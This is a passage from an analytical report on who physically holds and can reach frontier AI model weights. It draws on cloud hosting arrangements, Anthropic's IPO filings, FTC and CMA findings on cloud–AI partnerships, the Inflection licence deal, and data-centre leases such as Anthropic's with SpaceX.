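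Anthropic operates Claude in both Foundry hosting options. The current edition of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes the Azure option as an "Anthropic-operated service running on Azure infrastructure". Microsoft gained physical custody of the weights in June but does not run the model. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic also remains the "independent data processor" for prompts and outputs in the Azure option. As with the Claude Platform on AWS, the companies have not disclosed who controls the keys that decrypt the weights.

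By late November 2026, Foundry offered 18 Claude models, but customers could run only seven of them on Azure: Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5.5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5. The Fable and Mythos models were available only through the Anthropic-hosted option. Azure is the default for the seven, so a customer who keeps the default settings will be using weights on Microsoft's machines.

Anthropic aims to offer the same models and features in both options over time, so the absence of Fable and Mythos may be temporary. A shortage of suitable machines on Azure seems a more likely cause than a delay for new models or fear of theft. Fable is Anthropic's most capable generally available model and probably one of its largest, so each replica would take up a lot of hardware. A delay for new models wouldn't fully explain the absence, because Fable 5 was already on Foundry in June but still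 had no Azure option in November, while the newer Opus 5.5 had one. Fear of theft is unconvincing because Anthropic lets Google operate both Fable and Mythos.

Azure's guarantee that processing will stay in one area covers only the United States, and Anthropic can review content that its safety systems flag. InfoQ quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, would not allow the use of Claude through Foundry for reasons like these.

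Complaints like the bank's put pressure on Anthropic to make more copies of its weights. A cloud company can sell access to a model without holding its weights if customers don't mind where their prompts go. But if customers insist that their data stay in a particular place, someone has to put a copy of the weights there. The cloud company need only supply the machines, and the developer can keep running the model. Letting the cloud company run the model too, as Anthropic does with Google, is a commercial choice. It spares the developer the work of running another service and satisfies customers who want the cloud company, not the developer, to process their data.

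### What Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing

Anthropic's filing helps explain why the company shares its models with rivals. About 44% of its sales from January to September 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, Lichtenberg reports. These arrangements also let the three companies see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic told investors that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or reduce.

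The amended filing also puts Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft at $44.9 billion, up from $30 billion in the original deal. The minimums for Google and Amazon bring the total to about $276 billion, more than three times what Anthropic raised in its share offering. Microsoft, like Google, also bought more Anthropic shares in the $26 billion private sale at the time of the offering. Anthropic could not easily leave any of the three companies, even if it lost confidence in how one of them was protecting Claude.

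*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes by type the 33 exhibits Anthropic attached to the October filing. They include an investors' rights agreement, a chip lease, a bank credit agreement, two office leases, and five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google. Others cover staff pay, the company's charter and its trust.

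Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets Anthropic must hit to receive Google's money, and the amounts of computing capacity tied to Amazon's money. US rules let a company withhold terms it treats as confidential if they would not matter to an investor's decision.

Rijo's list doesn't include any contract under which Amazon or Google runs Claude for customers, any general cloud-services contract or any agreement with Microsoft. Those documents are the most likely to specify who may inspect the weights, who has the keys, whether a host may use what it learns and when it must delete its copies. Anthropic may have left them out because US companies generally don't have to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business. Investors therefore can't look up whether Google must delete Claude when their agreement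 ends, although they can look up the 9% interest rate on Anthropic's chip financing.

The list of published exhibits contains nothing like Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology, which suggests that neither Google nor Amazon received such a license in exchange for its investment. Anthropic would probably have had to disclose one, because a competitor's right to use and modify Claude would matter a great deal to anyone buying the shares. One of the unpublished hosting contracts could still contain a limited license. But the inference fits everything the companies have announced, in which the investors get shares and sales commissions while Anthropic keeps the rights to the model.

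### Where Claude's weights are

There is much better evidence about where models are served than about where they are trained. A company that sells a model has to tell customers where their data goes, which usually reveals where the model runs, but nobody has to publish where a training run takes place. This gap matters because training sites hold unfinished checkpoints.

Amazon is the clearest case, since Anthropic has said it trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Anthropic probably trains on Google's TPUs too. It calls AWS its "primary" training provider, which implies there are others, and it has committed more money per year to Google than to Amazon. However, the published totals do not separate training from serving, and a company with Anthropic's sales could use a very large number of TPUs just to answer requests. Some of the TPUs may be outside Google's own data centers, because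 Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom.

For Microsoft, the $44.9 billion commitment is compatible with training on Azure but could equally pay for serving alone.

| Hyperscaler | Weights there for training? | Weights there for serving? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Known. Anthropic trains Claude on Trainium2 chips, many of them in a cluster that Amazon built for it. | Known. AWS operates Claude on Bedrock, and Anthropic runs its own services on AWS machines. |
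| Google | Likely. Anthropic has ordered up to a million TPUs and implies that AWS is not its only training provider, but the totals don't separate training from serving. | Known. Google operates Claude on Agent Platform, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic runs a second version on Google's machines. |
| Microsoft | Not known. Anthropic has committed to spending $44.9 billion, but its purpose is unclear. | Known for seven Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, which Anthropic has run on Azure since Foundry's general release or later. Not known for Fable and Mythos, which Foundry customers reach on Anthropic's infrastructure. |

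## What competition authorities found about partners' access

Anthropic has not published the contracts under which Amazon and Google run Claude, but competition authorities can order companies to hand over such documents. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) both obtained private agreements between cloud companies and AI developers, along with internal papers written by executives, and both later published summaries.

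These summaries are better evidence than press releases because officials had the contracts and could check what the companies told them against what executives had written earlier, when they were not trying to persuade a regulator. But the officials were looking for harm to competition and did not examine how well partners protect model weights. They also removed confidential passages, often from the sentences that describe access to the models.

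### The FTC's study of three partnerships

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order a company to answer questions and supply documents even if it does not suspect the company of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It demanded every agreement between the partners, including side letters, and papers prepared for senior managers on exclusivity and privileged access. The companies also had to describe their influence over each other's decisions and hand over anything they had given to other governments on the same subjects.

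The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It draws on material the companies supplied through September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the staff blacked out names and usually wrote only that "at least one" or "multiple" partnerships had a particular feature.

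Anthropic is the developer in two of the three partnerships, so any feature described as part of "multiple" partnerships must appear in Anthropic's deal with Amazon, its deal with Google, or both. A feature described as part of "at least one" partnership could appear only in Microsoft's.

| What the cloud company got | Partnerships with this feature | Must Amazon or Google have had it? |
|---|---|---|
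| Access to some of the developer's core technology | Multiple | Yes |
| Limits on what the developer could share with other clouds | Multiple | Yes |
| New models no later than the developer's own customers | At least one | No |
| The model's outputs, for training its own models | At least one | No |
| An exchange of employees with the developer | At least one | No, Microsoft had one |
| A chance to advise the developer's leadership | At least one | No |

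The staff used "core technology" to mean the models themselves, training methods and related source code. In some cases the cloud company could also test or commercialize what it received. Amazon or Google therefore had access to some of Anthropic's core technology by 2024, but not necessarily through a license like Microsoft's. A company that runs Claude for its customers has access to the model and a right to make money from it, so an ordinary hosting contract could fit the staff's description.

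A cloud company that hosts a model needs to know how to deploy it but not how the developer trained it. The staff wrote that the partnerships would give cloud companies direct access to development methods, as well as to model specifications and the processes for testing and deploying models. Early in one partnership, the cloud company's list of possible collaborations included "pretraining algorithmic insights" (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training) and using its partner's models for research. Such research would serve the cloud company's own purposes, and neither Amazon nor Google is publicly known to have permission to use a partner's models that way. However, the list described possibilities, and Microsoft could have written it.

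The cloud companies had a clear motive to learn from their partners. One described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another wrote that it could learn the "art" of refining models faster with a partner than by waiting for its own models to mature. One of the five companies described a risk of cloud partners "cloning" the developers' research.

### How models and methods reached the partners

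One cloud company's "core ask" was to offer new models and updates at the same time as the developer. In at least one partnership, according to the FTC, the developer effectively could not release a model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all ran their partners' models themselves at the time, so a partner with this right would have needed the weights early enough to load and test them before the public release. A developer that wanted to hold a finished model back from its partner would have had to delay its own launch.

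Partners could also learn about IP and technology through employees, which a count of who holds the model files would miss. In at least one partnership, staff could join teams at the other company, develop products with them and spend most of their time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on such information. This fits Nadella's testimony that Microsoft could place 20 people inside OpenAI.

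At least one cloud company had its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, which it expected to speed up its development. A partner may therefore be able to reproduce part of what makes the weights valuable even under an agreement that keeps them confidential.

The partners also received business information. One cloud company could see its partner developer's weekly revenue trends, and another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the infrastructure that AI would need. Cloud companies had thus recognized the benefit of such information before Anthropic warned investors that its hosts might learn things that help their own AI products.

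The cloud companies' formal influence was more limited. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the developer, and in at least one, the cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. The staff found that companies used these rights to different degrees. A partner could learn from advance notice that an unreleased model exists, but the notice does not entitle it to a copy.

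None of the questions in the FTC's orders mentions weights, encryption keys or security. So the staff could learn that a partner had access to a model without learning whether the partner had the files, whether its engineers could copy them, or what it had to delete when the contract ended.

### The commissioners' disagreement

The FTC released the report on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. FTC chair Lina Khan said in the press release that such partnerships could lock developers in, deprive start-ups of what they need and reveal sensitive information.

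Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported the release only in part. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, stressed that AI could drive innovation, economic growth and productivity. Holyoak also issued her own statement. Both statements nonetheless echoed calls for more enforcement against Big Tech, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*.

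In their report, the FTC staff described the partnerships' effects on competition as "areas to watch" and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Seven months later, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still considered the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration. That uncertainty is about what the FTC will do about the partnerships, and it has little bearing on the factual findings, which rest on the companies' own documents.

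### When UK law treats a partnership as a merger

The CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation". This means that two businesses come under common ownership or control and the deal meets one of two size tests. Either the target's UK turnover exceeds a set threshold, or the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal adds to that share. For a completed deal, the CMA generally has only four months to act after the facts become public.

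Control has three levels in this test. The highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority. The lowest is material influence, the ability to sway the company's policy but not dictate it. Policy here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial goals.

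A partner can gain material influence without buying shares. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, a commercial agreement may be enough if it makes one company economically dependent on the other. For AI developers, the CMA considers commitments to buy computing, agreements to distribute models and the prospect of future collaboration. Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral combined Azure computing, distribution of Mistral's models on Azure and a convertible loan. The CMA applied this approach to the partnership and decided that it did not qualify as a merger.

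This test is a poor guide to who has the weights, because a host can run a complete copy of a model with no say in the developer's strategy, and an investor can veto the developer's major decisions without ever receiving the weights. In the hypothetical case above, Tidewater could copy Larkfield's model immediately, but the CMA might well find that Tidewater had no material influence if Larkfield had plenty of other ways to sell the model.

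### Microsoft's license and hiring deal with Inflection

Inflection AI was a start-up of about 70 people that made its own models and a chatbot called Pi. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, and several of his colleagues. The CMA disclosed a license that September, and NBC Los Angeles reported that month that Microsoft had not published details of any license.

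The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the arrangement. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and almost the entire team moved. It paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property and, separately, for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. It also increased a line of credit to Inflection and agreed that some of the people it had hired would keep providing Inflection with technical support during a transition period. The CMA redacted the prices.

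Microsoft argued that it had not acquired a business. UK merger law does not cover the purchase of "bare assets", the separate inputs that any company might buy on the open market. For example, a company that buys used ovens and hires bakers from several shops has not taken over a bakery. Microsoft said that it had likewise hired individuals who chose to resign, and that Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone.

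The CMA rejected this because the parts were worth more together. Microsoft got a team that already shared projects, priorities and ways of working, and that continued its consumer AI work at Microsoft. The CMA also pointed out that the waiver of legal claims was a condition of the job offers, so the moves were part of a coordinated deal.

The CMA found that the team and its know-how would have been enough by themselves to count as a business, and that the license "reinforces" this conclusion. The decision therefore doesn't mean that every license to a frontier model is a merger. It also shows that a company can obtain rights to another developer's models, and the people who know how to use them, without buying the developer.

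The license covered "the entirety" of Inflection's existing IP relevant to developing models and chatbots. That would normally include model weights, so Microsoft probably had a legal right to use the weights of Inflection's latest model, Inflection 2.5. But the CMA blacked out the detailed list of what the license included and published nothing showing that Inflection delivered the files.

Microsoft's explanation suggests it may not have wanted them. It told the CMA that the license was meant to let its new employees use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. It also said it had no interest in a second chatbot, because it had already built Copilot. This account helped Microsoft argue that it had only hired people, but it is plausible because Microsoft already had OpenAI's stronger models.

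Microsoft faced few obstacles to running Inflection's models if it wanted to. The engineers who had built them now worked for Microsoft and knew the architecture and the code. Some also supported Inflection's systems under the transition agreement, which probably gave them operational access to those systems for a time while they were Microsoft employees.

Microsoft also acquired access to computing clusters. Inflection had worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build what Inflection called one of the world's largest AI clusters. If Microsoft took over machines on which Inflection had trained or run its models, it might also have gained custody of any weights still stored there. The CMA blacked out the details and did not rely on the clusters in its decision.

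Inflection lost most of its team but kept its models. It continued to operate Pi and announced that it would offer Inflection 2.5 to other companies, including through Azure. A license can give another company the right to use a model's weights while the original developer keeps that right too. Outsiders who see the developer still selling the model may not know that another company can also use it.

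The CMA doubted that such a model would stay valuable for long. It found that technology in this field quickly becomes obsolete, and that IP is unlikely to keep its value unless a capable team keeps developing it. Microsoft had faced the same problem with its copies of OpenAI's models in November 2023. But long after a copy stops being competitive, it may still be useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

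On September 4, 2024, the CMA concluded that the deal was a merger but cleared it. The deal met the size test only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's chatbots, given Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. On that basis, Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of UK visits to the chatbot websites in the data, and Inflection contributed at most five percentage points of that share. Inflection's chatbot was the tenth largest the CMA assessed, and its rivals did not see it as much of a threat. The CMA therefore had no competition concern serious enough to justify a longer investigation, and it imposed no conditions on the license.

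Other cloud companies made similar deals that year. The FTC's staff wrote that Amazon reportedly hired executives from the start-up Adept and licensed its technology in June 2024, and that Google hired the founders of Character.AI and licensed its models in August. None of these three transfers would appear in a record of company purchases.

### Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic

The CMA began investigating Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in August 2024 and Google's in October. It closed both investigations by the end of the year, deciding that neither partnership qualified for review.

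The CMA's reasons differed between the two cases. Anthropic's UK turnover and its combined share of supply with Amazon were too low, so the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In Google's case, the CMA found that Google had not acquired material influence.

Both cloud companies were already offering Claude on their own platforms when the CMA made these decisions. Google had copies of the model on its machines and could run them, and the finding on influence did not change that. Google could hold the weights without being able to steer Anthropic because its shares carried no votes and Anthropic could also sell Claude through Amazon.

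The partnerships have also grown much larger since these findings. The FTC's staff put Google's publicly reported investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion, less than a tenth of the total by November 2026, and Anthropic has since committed to buy far more computing from Google. The CMA treats dependence on a supplier as a possible source of influence, so it might not reach the same conclusion about Google now.

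### Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on December 8, 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and announced its decision on March 5, 2025 (CMA, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). It suspected that Microsoft's part in Altman's return either showed that Microsoft had a new degree of control over OpenAI or gave it that control.

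Microsoft acknowledged during the CMA's inquiry that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but later told the CMA about Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" and gave examples of Microsoft using these possible levers, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The CMA blacked out the inputs, so it is unclear whether they included access to OpenAI's models or methods.

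Too much time had passed for the CMA to review the influence over OpenAI that Microsoft acquired in 2019, so it could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. It concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, partly because OpenAI had recently become less reliant on Microsoft for computing. The partnership therefore did not qualify as a merger.

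Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, warned against reading the decision as a "clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The campaign group Foxglove saw it as a sign that the government's push for economic growth had left the CMA "defanged", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*. The CMA's description of the contracts still fills several gaps in the public record.

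OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft required it to host all its models and services solely on Azure. Microsoft therefore had physical custody of the models, including unreleased ones, because the contract required it and not just because OpenAI chose Azure as its supplier.

The requirement had loosened by January 2025. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, and it allowed OpenAI to build capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training. OpenAI's API still had to run on Azure, but OpenAI could now train a new model in a data center that Microsoft did not own and bring it to Azure only when OpenAI was ready to sell it.

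The CMA also found that OpenAI had disclosure duties to Microsoft, but it redacted what they covered. They could have covered unreleased models, research results or only the technical details that Microsoft needed for its products. The companies' later announcements do not mention these duties.

The license gave Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's IP, except that OpenAI kept identical rights for itself. OpenAI alone had rights to certain IP that the contract excluded, including IP related to AGI. This exclusion supports the narrower reading of the old AGI clause, under which Microsoft would have kept the models it already had. It is not conclusive, because another clause that the CMA did not summarize could have ended the whole license when OpenAI declared AGI.

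The 2023 agreement on development and commercialization was due to end in 2030. If the license had the same term, the October 2025 deal gave Microsoft roughly two more years of access to OpenAI's models. But a license can outlast the agreement that created it, and the CMA did not say what would happen to Microsoft's copies.

According to the CMA, Microsoft alone was responsible under the 2019 agreements for commercializing new technology from the partnership. In 2021, OpenAI gained permission to commercialize some of it. By 2023, both companies could sell products based on OpenAI's IP, subject to restrictions that the CMA mostly redacted. One restriction barred both companies from doing something with OpenAI's models, but the description of what they couldn't do is redacted. It may have been a ban on publishing the weights, because the companies announced in October 2025 that OpenAI could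 now release the weights of some models.

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten these terms twice since the decision and dropped the exclusivity that worried the CMA. The duty to disclose may still apply, since neither company has announced that it ended.

### Inquiries in the European Union and Germany

The European Commission considered in 2024 whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger law, and decided it could not because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. The EU test requires more than material influence, so the Commission and the CMA could agree on the facts and still classify the relationship differently.

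Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review deals that give a company "material competitive influence", a standard closer to the British one. In November 2023 it concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not require its approval, because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when Microsoft first invested.

A year later the Bundeskartellamt examined the Inflection deal and agreed with the CMA that hiring nearly the whole team and licensing the company's IP amounted to a takeover. But it had no power to intervene because Inflection had no substantial business in Germany. A developer with few customers can still have a capable model, so deals in which a large company obtains a model before many people use it are among the most likely to escape merger review.

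## Rented data centers where the developer runs its own software

A developer that rents servers runs its model on them itself. When Anthropic rents them, its own engineers log in, install their software, copy the weights across and decide who gets an account. The landlord keeps the building and usually the hardware, and often controls the network and the firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine and manages its parts. This differs from a managed model service, such as Amazon's or Google's offering of Claude, where Anthropic delivers the weights and the cloud company's engineers operate them.

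These rentals have become very large. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing and attributes 89% of their value to those two developers. Much of the money goes to hyperscalers, but OpenAI and Anthropic also rent from smaller cloud companies, chip makers and, in Anthropic's case, SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer.

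### What the landlord's staff can touch

In a whole-site lease, the tenant rents all or much of a building and either brings its own servers or leases them from someone else. The landlord's staff maintain the power and cooling and usually control the outer doors. They don't need a login to the servers and have no routine reason to open one, but they may be able to reach one physically. Tenants can reduce the risk of such access with locked cages, cameras and their own guards.

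In a bare-metal rental, the landlord owns the servers and gives the tenant complete machines, with none of the landlord's software running underneath the tenant's operating system. The landlord's technicians run the network switches, update the firmware, and replace failed parts, including drives. They generally also control each server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the server or reload its firmware even when the main processor is off. Someone with access to that controller may be able to change what the server runs the next time it starts, without touching the machine.

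An ordinary cloud customer rents virtual machines. The cloud provider's software, called a hypervisor, divides a physical server into several virtual machines and controls the memory each one uses. An engineer who can alter the hypervisor could in principle read a model's weights while the model is running, unless confidential computing or a similar defense prevents it. The provider often also supplies the storage and the service that manages encryption keys.

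A landlord always has physical custody of the weights, but its operational access ranges from almost none in a whole-site lease to potentially complete in an ordinary cloud. You can't tell from the size of a contract how much access the landlord has, because a developer can rent every server on a site and still rely on the landlord's technicians to keep them running.

### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

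SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired his AI developer xAI, which makes the Grok models and built the Colossus data centers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1 in Memphis, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic was so short of computing power that it had been limiting how much its customers could use Claude.

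SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later, when it filed to sell its own shares. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title. Gizmodo reported that Musk described a much shorter commitment, a "180 day lease" with 90 days' notice after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term.

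The companies have since replaced those terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared both companies' filings and found that by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, paying about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. Neither company can give notice to end one agreement until January 2027, or the other until March 2027. After the 90-day notice period, the first could end in early April and the second at the end of May.

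SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements", which suggests that its technicians maintain the servers. That would make the arrangement closer to bare-metal rental than to a building lease, even though Anthropic took all of Colossus 1. Neither company has said how they divide the work.

Anthropic almost certainly keeps finished Claude weights at Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware reported that it uses the site for inference because the mixture of chip designs there made training Grok inefficient. The payments to SpaceX also suggest heavy use. An unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing that quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The amounts are so close that all of this spending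 very likely went to SpaceX, though the match doesn't prove it.

Musk said he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. But Cape Fear Advisors notes that by June, Anthropic's agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs across both clusters. Some of Anthropic's machines may therefore be close to the ones xAI uses to train Grok, and the same technicians may service both.

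Few thieves could exploit Claude's weights as fully as xAI, which has the accelerators, inference engineers and customers to do so. But SpaceX has a strong reason to be trustworthy. It earns more than half its money from renting computing to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), and other tenants would be unlikely to stay if it stole from one of them. A theft ordered by management therefore seems unlikely. A single employee who copied the weights for xAI's benefit, or for a foreign buyer, would have much less to lose than the company.

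After the announcement, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI took actions that "harm humanity". Willison said Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. The condition was not in the press release, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that the contract includes it. If it does, SpaceX might be able to end Anthropic's access without giving it the usual 90 days to move out.

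### What happens to the drives when a lease ends

SpaceX has told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it would rent the machines to other customers or use them for its own models if Anthropic left. A server that had held Claude could therefore run xAI's software next.

Turning a machine off clears the weights from an accelerator's memory within seconds or minutes, but not from drives. Operators often keep copies on drives inside each server, so that a crashed replica can restart quickly, and on shared storage elsewhere in the building. Drives that failed during the lease may still be readable in a laboratory, and they are easier to overlook because a technician may have removed them months earlier and boxed them for return to the manufacturer.

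220,000 GPUs fill 27,500 servers at eight GPUs per server, a common design. A wiping program that missed one server in a thousand would leave files on 27 or 28 of them. Each of those might hold only the part of the weights that its own GPUs needed, although some operators store the whole model on every server to simplify restarts.

If the tenant encrypts every drive from the first day and keeps the keys itself, it can destroy the keys when the lease ends and make all the drives unreadable, including any it has lost track of. This works only if the landlord never had the keys and nobody saved an unencrypted copy of the weights. Otherwise the tenant has to overwrite or shred each drive, and shredding requires the landlord's consent because the landlord usually owns the drives.

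A tenant with 90 days' notice has plenty of time to erase its model weights. A sudden eviction is more dangerous because the landlord controls the network and could disconnect the tenant's engineers while the servers were still running. The weights would then remain in memory in readable form, and the developer would have no way to erase them. Anthropic could guard against this by having its software delete the encryption keys and shut the model down whenever it loses contact, but then an ordinary network fault would interrupt service to its customers.

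Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has filed the agreements, so outsiders can't check who must wipe the drives, who inspects the work, or whether Anthropic may destroy hardware it doesn't own. SpaceX told the SEC that it didn't have to file them because they were ordinary business contracts that either side could end on 90 days' notice.

These questions may soon matter in practice. Anthropic has told investors that it intends to replace short-term computing capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated sites open. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) predicts that Anthropic will drop SpaceX first among its suppliers, because SpaceX costs the most per month and is the easiest to leave.

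### Who owns the chips, runs the site and lends the money

At Colossus, SpaceX owns the chips and runs the site. Several of Anthropic's newer arrangements split those roles among largely unrelated companies. In one such approach, which it calls "Anthropic Direct", Anthropic secures space in dedicated data centers early, then leases the chips to fill them once it knows better how much computing it needs.

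Fluidstack, a cloud company, develops some of these sites. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion program with Fluidstack to build data centers in Texas and New York. A month later Hut 8, a former bitcoin-mining company, announced a similar project in Louisiana. Hut 8 owns the building and leases it to Fluidstack for 15 years, Fluidstack provides the capacity to Anthropic, and Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent. Anthropic's weights would be on a site whose owner, operator and guarantor are three different companies. Of the three, only Google is known to have permission to sell Claude, and only through its own cloud service.

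Yet another company may own the chips. In *Anthropic's S-1*, Smalera (2026) described a financing of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. A company created for the purpose would borrow the money, buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, would cover part of the lenders' losses if the chips lost too much value.

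Anthropic's October filing describes a lease with Broadcom itself. According to Rijo, an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly rent for the equipment, and Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of that rent in notes (promises to pay later). Broadcom adds the interest on the notes to the debt instead of collecting it in cash. It is unclear whether this lease covers the same chips as the Apollo and Blackstone financing. Under either arrangement, Anthropic doesn't own the chips, and their owner doesn't have to employ anyone at the site.

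Most of these TPUs have yet to arrive. Broadcom told investors that it would supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. That is on top of the gigawatt Anthropic was due to get through Google Cloud in 2026. Anthropic also plans to buy an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of further TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Google will be only one of the suppliers, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), so the order could also increase the number of companies hosting Anthropic's TPUs.

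Lambda and Nscale, two smaller companies that rent out GPUs, together have contracts with Anthropic worth up to $86 billion, according to draft figures in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Some of this capacity may never be built. Lambda loses $34.9 billion of its contract if it can't secure a lease on a building, and Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs. In all, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments depends on conditions like these or on contracts that can be terminated. Nearly all of that spending falls after September 2027, so most of the sites involved are unlikely to hold any model weights yet.

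The list of suppliers in Anthropic's prospectus is also incomplete. Akamai, best known for delivering web pages from servers near their readers, has disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai. A count of hosts based only on what developers publish would miss Akamai.

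### OpenAI's other landlords

Oracle is OpenAI's largest landlord apart from Microsoft. Their contract is worth about $300 billion, according to AIStockWire, and is part of Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI started with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI hadn't published a stock market filing by mid-November 2026, so much less is known about its contracts than about Anthropic's, including how OpenAI could exit most of them.

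Oracle generally owns the computers and leases the buildings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites Oracle's statement that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes to computing equipment. At the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, the data center developer Crusoe constructed the buildings, partly with loans from JPMorgan, and Oracle installed the Nvidia racks. Crusoe's staff have access to the building systems and Oracle's to the servers.

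OpenAI said in July 2025 that it had begun early training and inference at Abilene. Oracle's machines have therefore held OpenAI's weights since then, probably including unfinished checkpoints. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more American sites, in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and the Midwest, two of them led by SoftBank rather than Oracle. The announcement is evidence only of planned capacity, and concluding that OpenAI has placed a model at any of these sites would require separate evidence for that site.

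In 2025, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in GPUs, signed contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion. CoreWeave owns the GPUs, often keeps them in buildings it leases, and rents out many of its servers as bare metal. OpenAI has probably run frontier models on CoreWeave's servers, given the size of the contracts and the time since they were signed.

Google Cloud became a supplier to OpenAI in July 2025, when OpenAI listed it among the companies whose infrastructure would run ChatGPT and the OpenAI API. OpenAI was then an ordinary tenant running its own service. Under a separate arrangement, Google opened a preview in October 2026 in which it sells OpenAI's models to Google's own customers.

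In January 2026 OpenAI added Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips designed for fast responses, as a computing supplier. A month later OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small, fast coding model that runs on those chips. Because Cerebras both builds the chips and operates its own data centers, it may have had to help adapt the model's code. If so, its engineers probably had more contact with the weights than engineers at a company that only rents out data centers.

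| Developer and supplier | Who owns the chips | Who runs the site | Are frontier weights there? |
|---|---|---|---|
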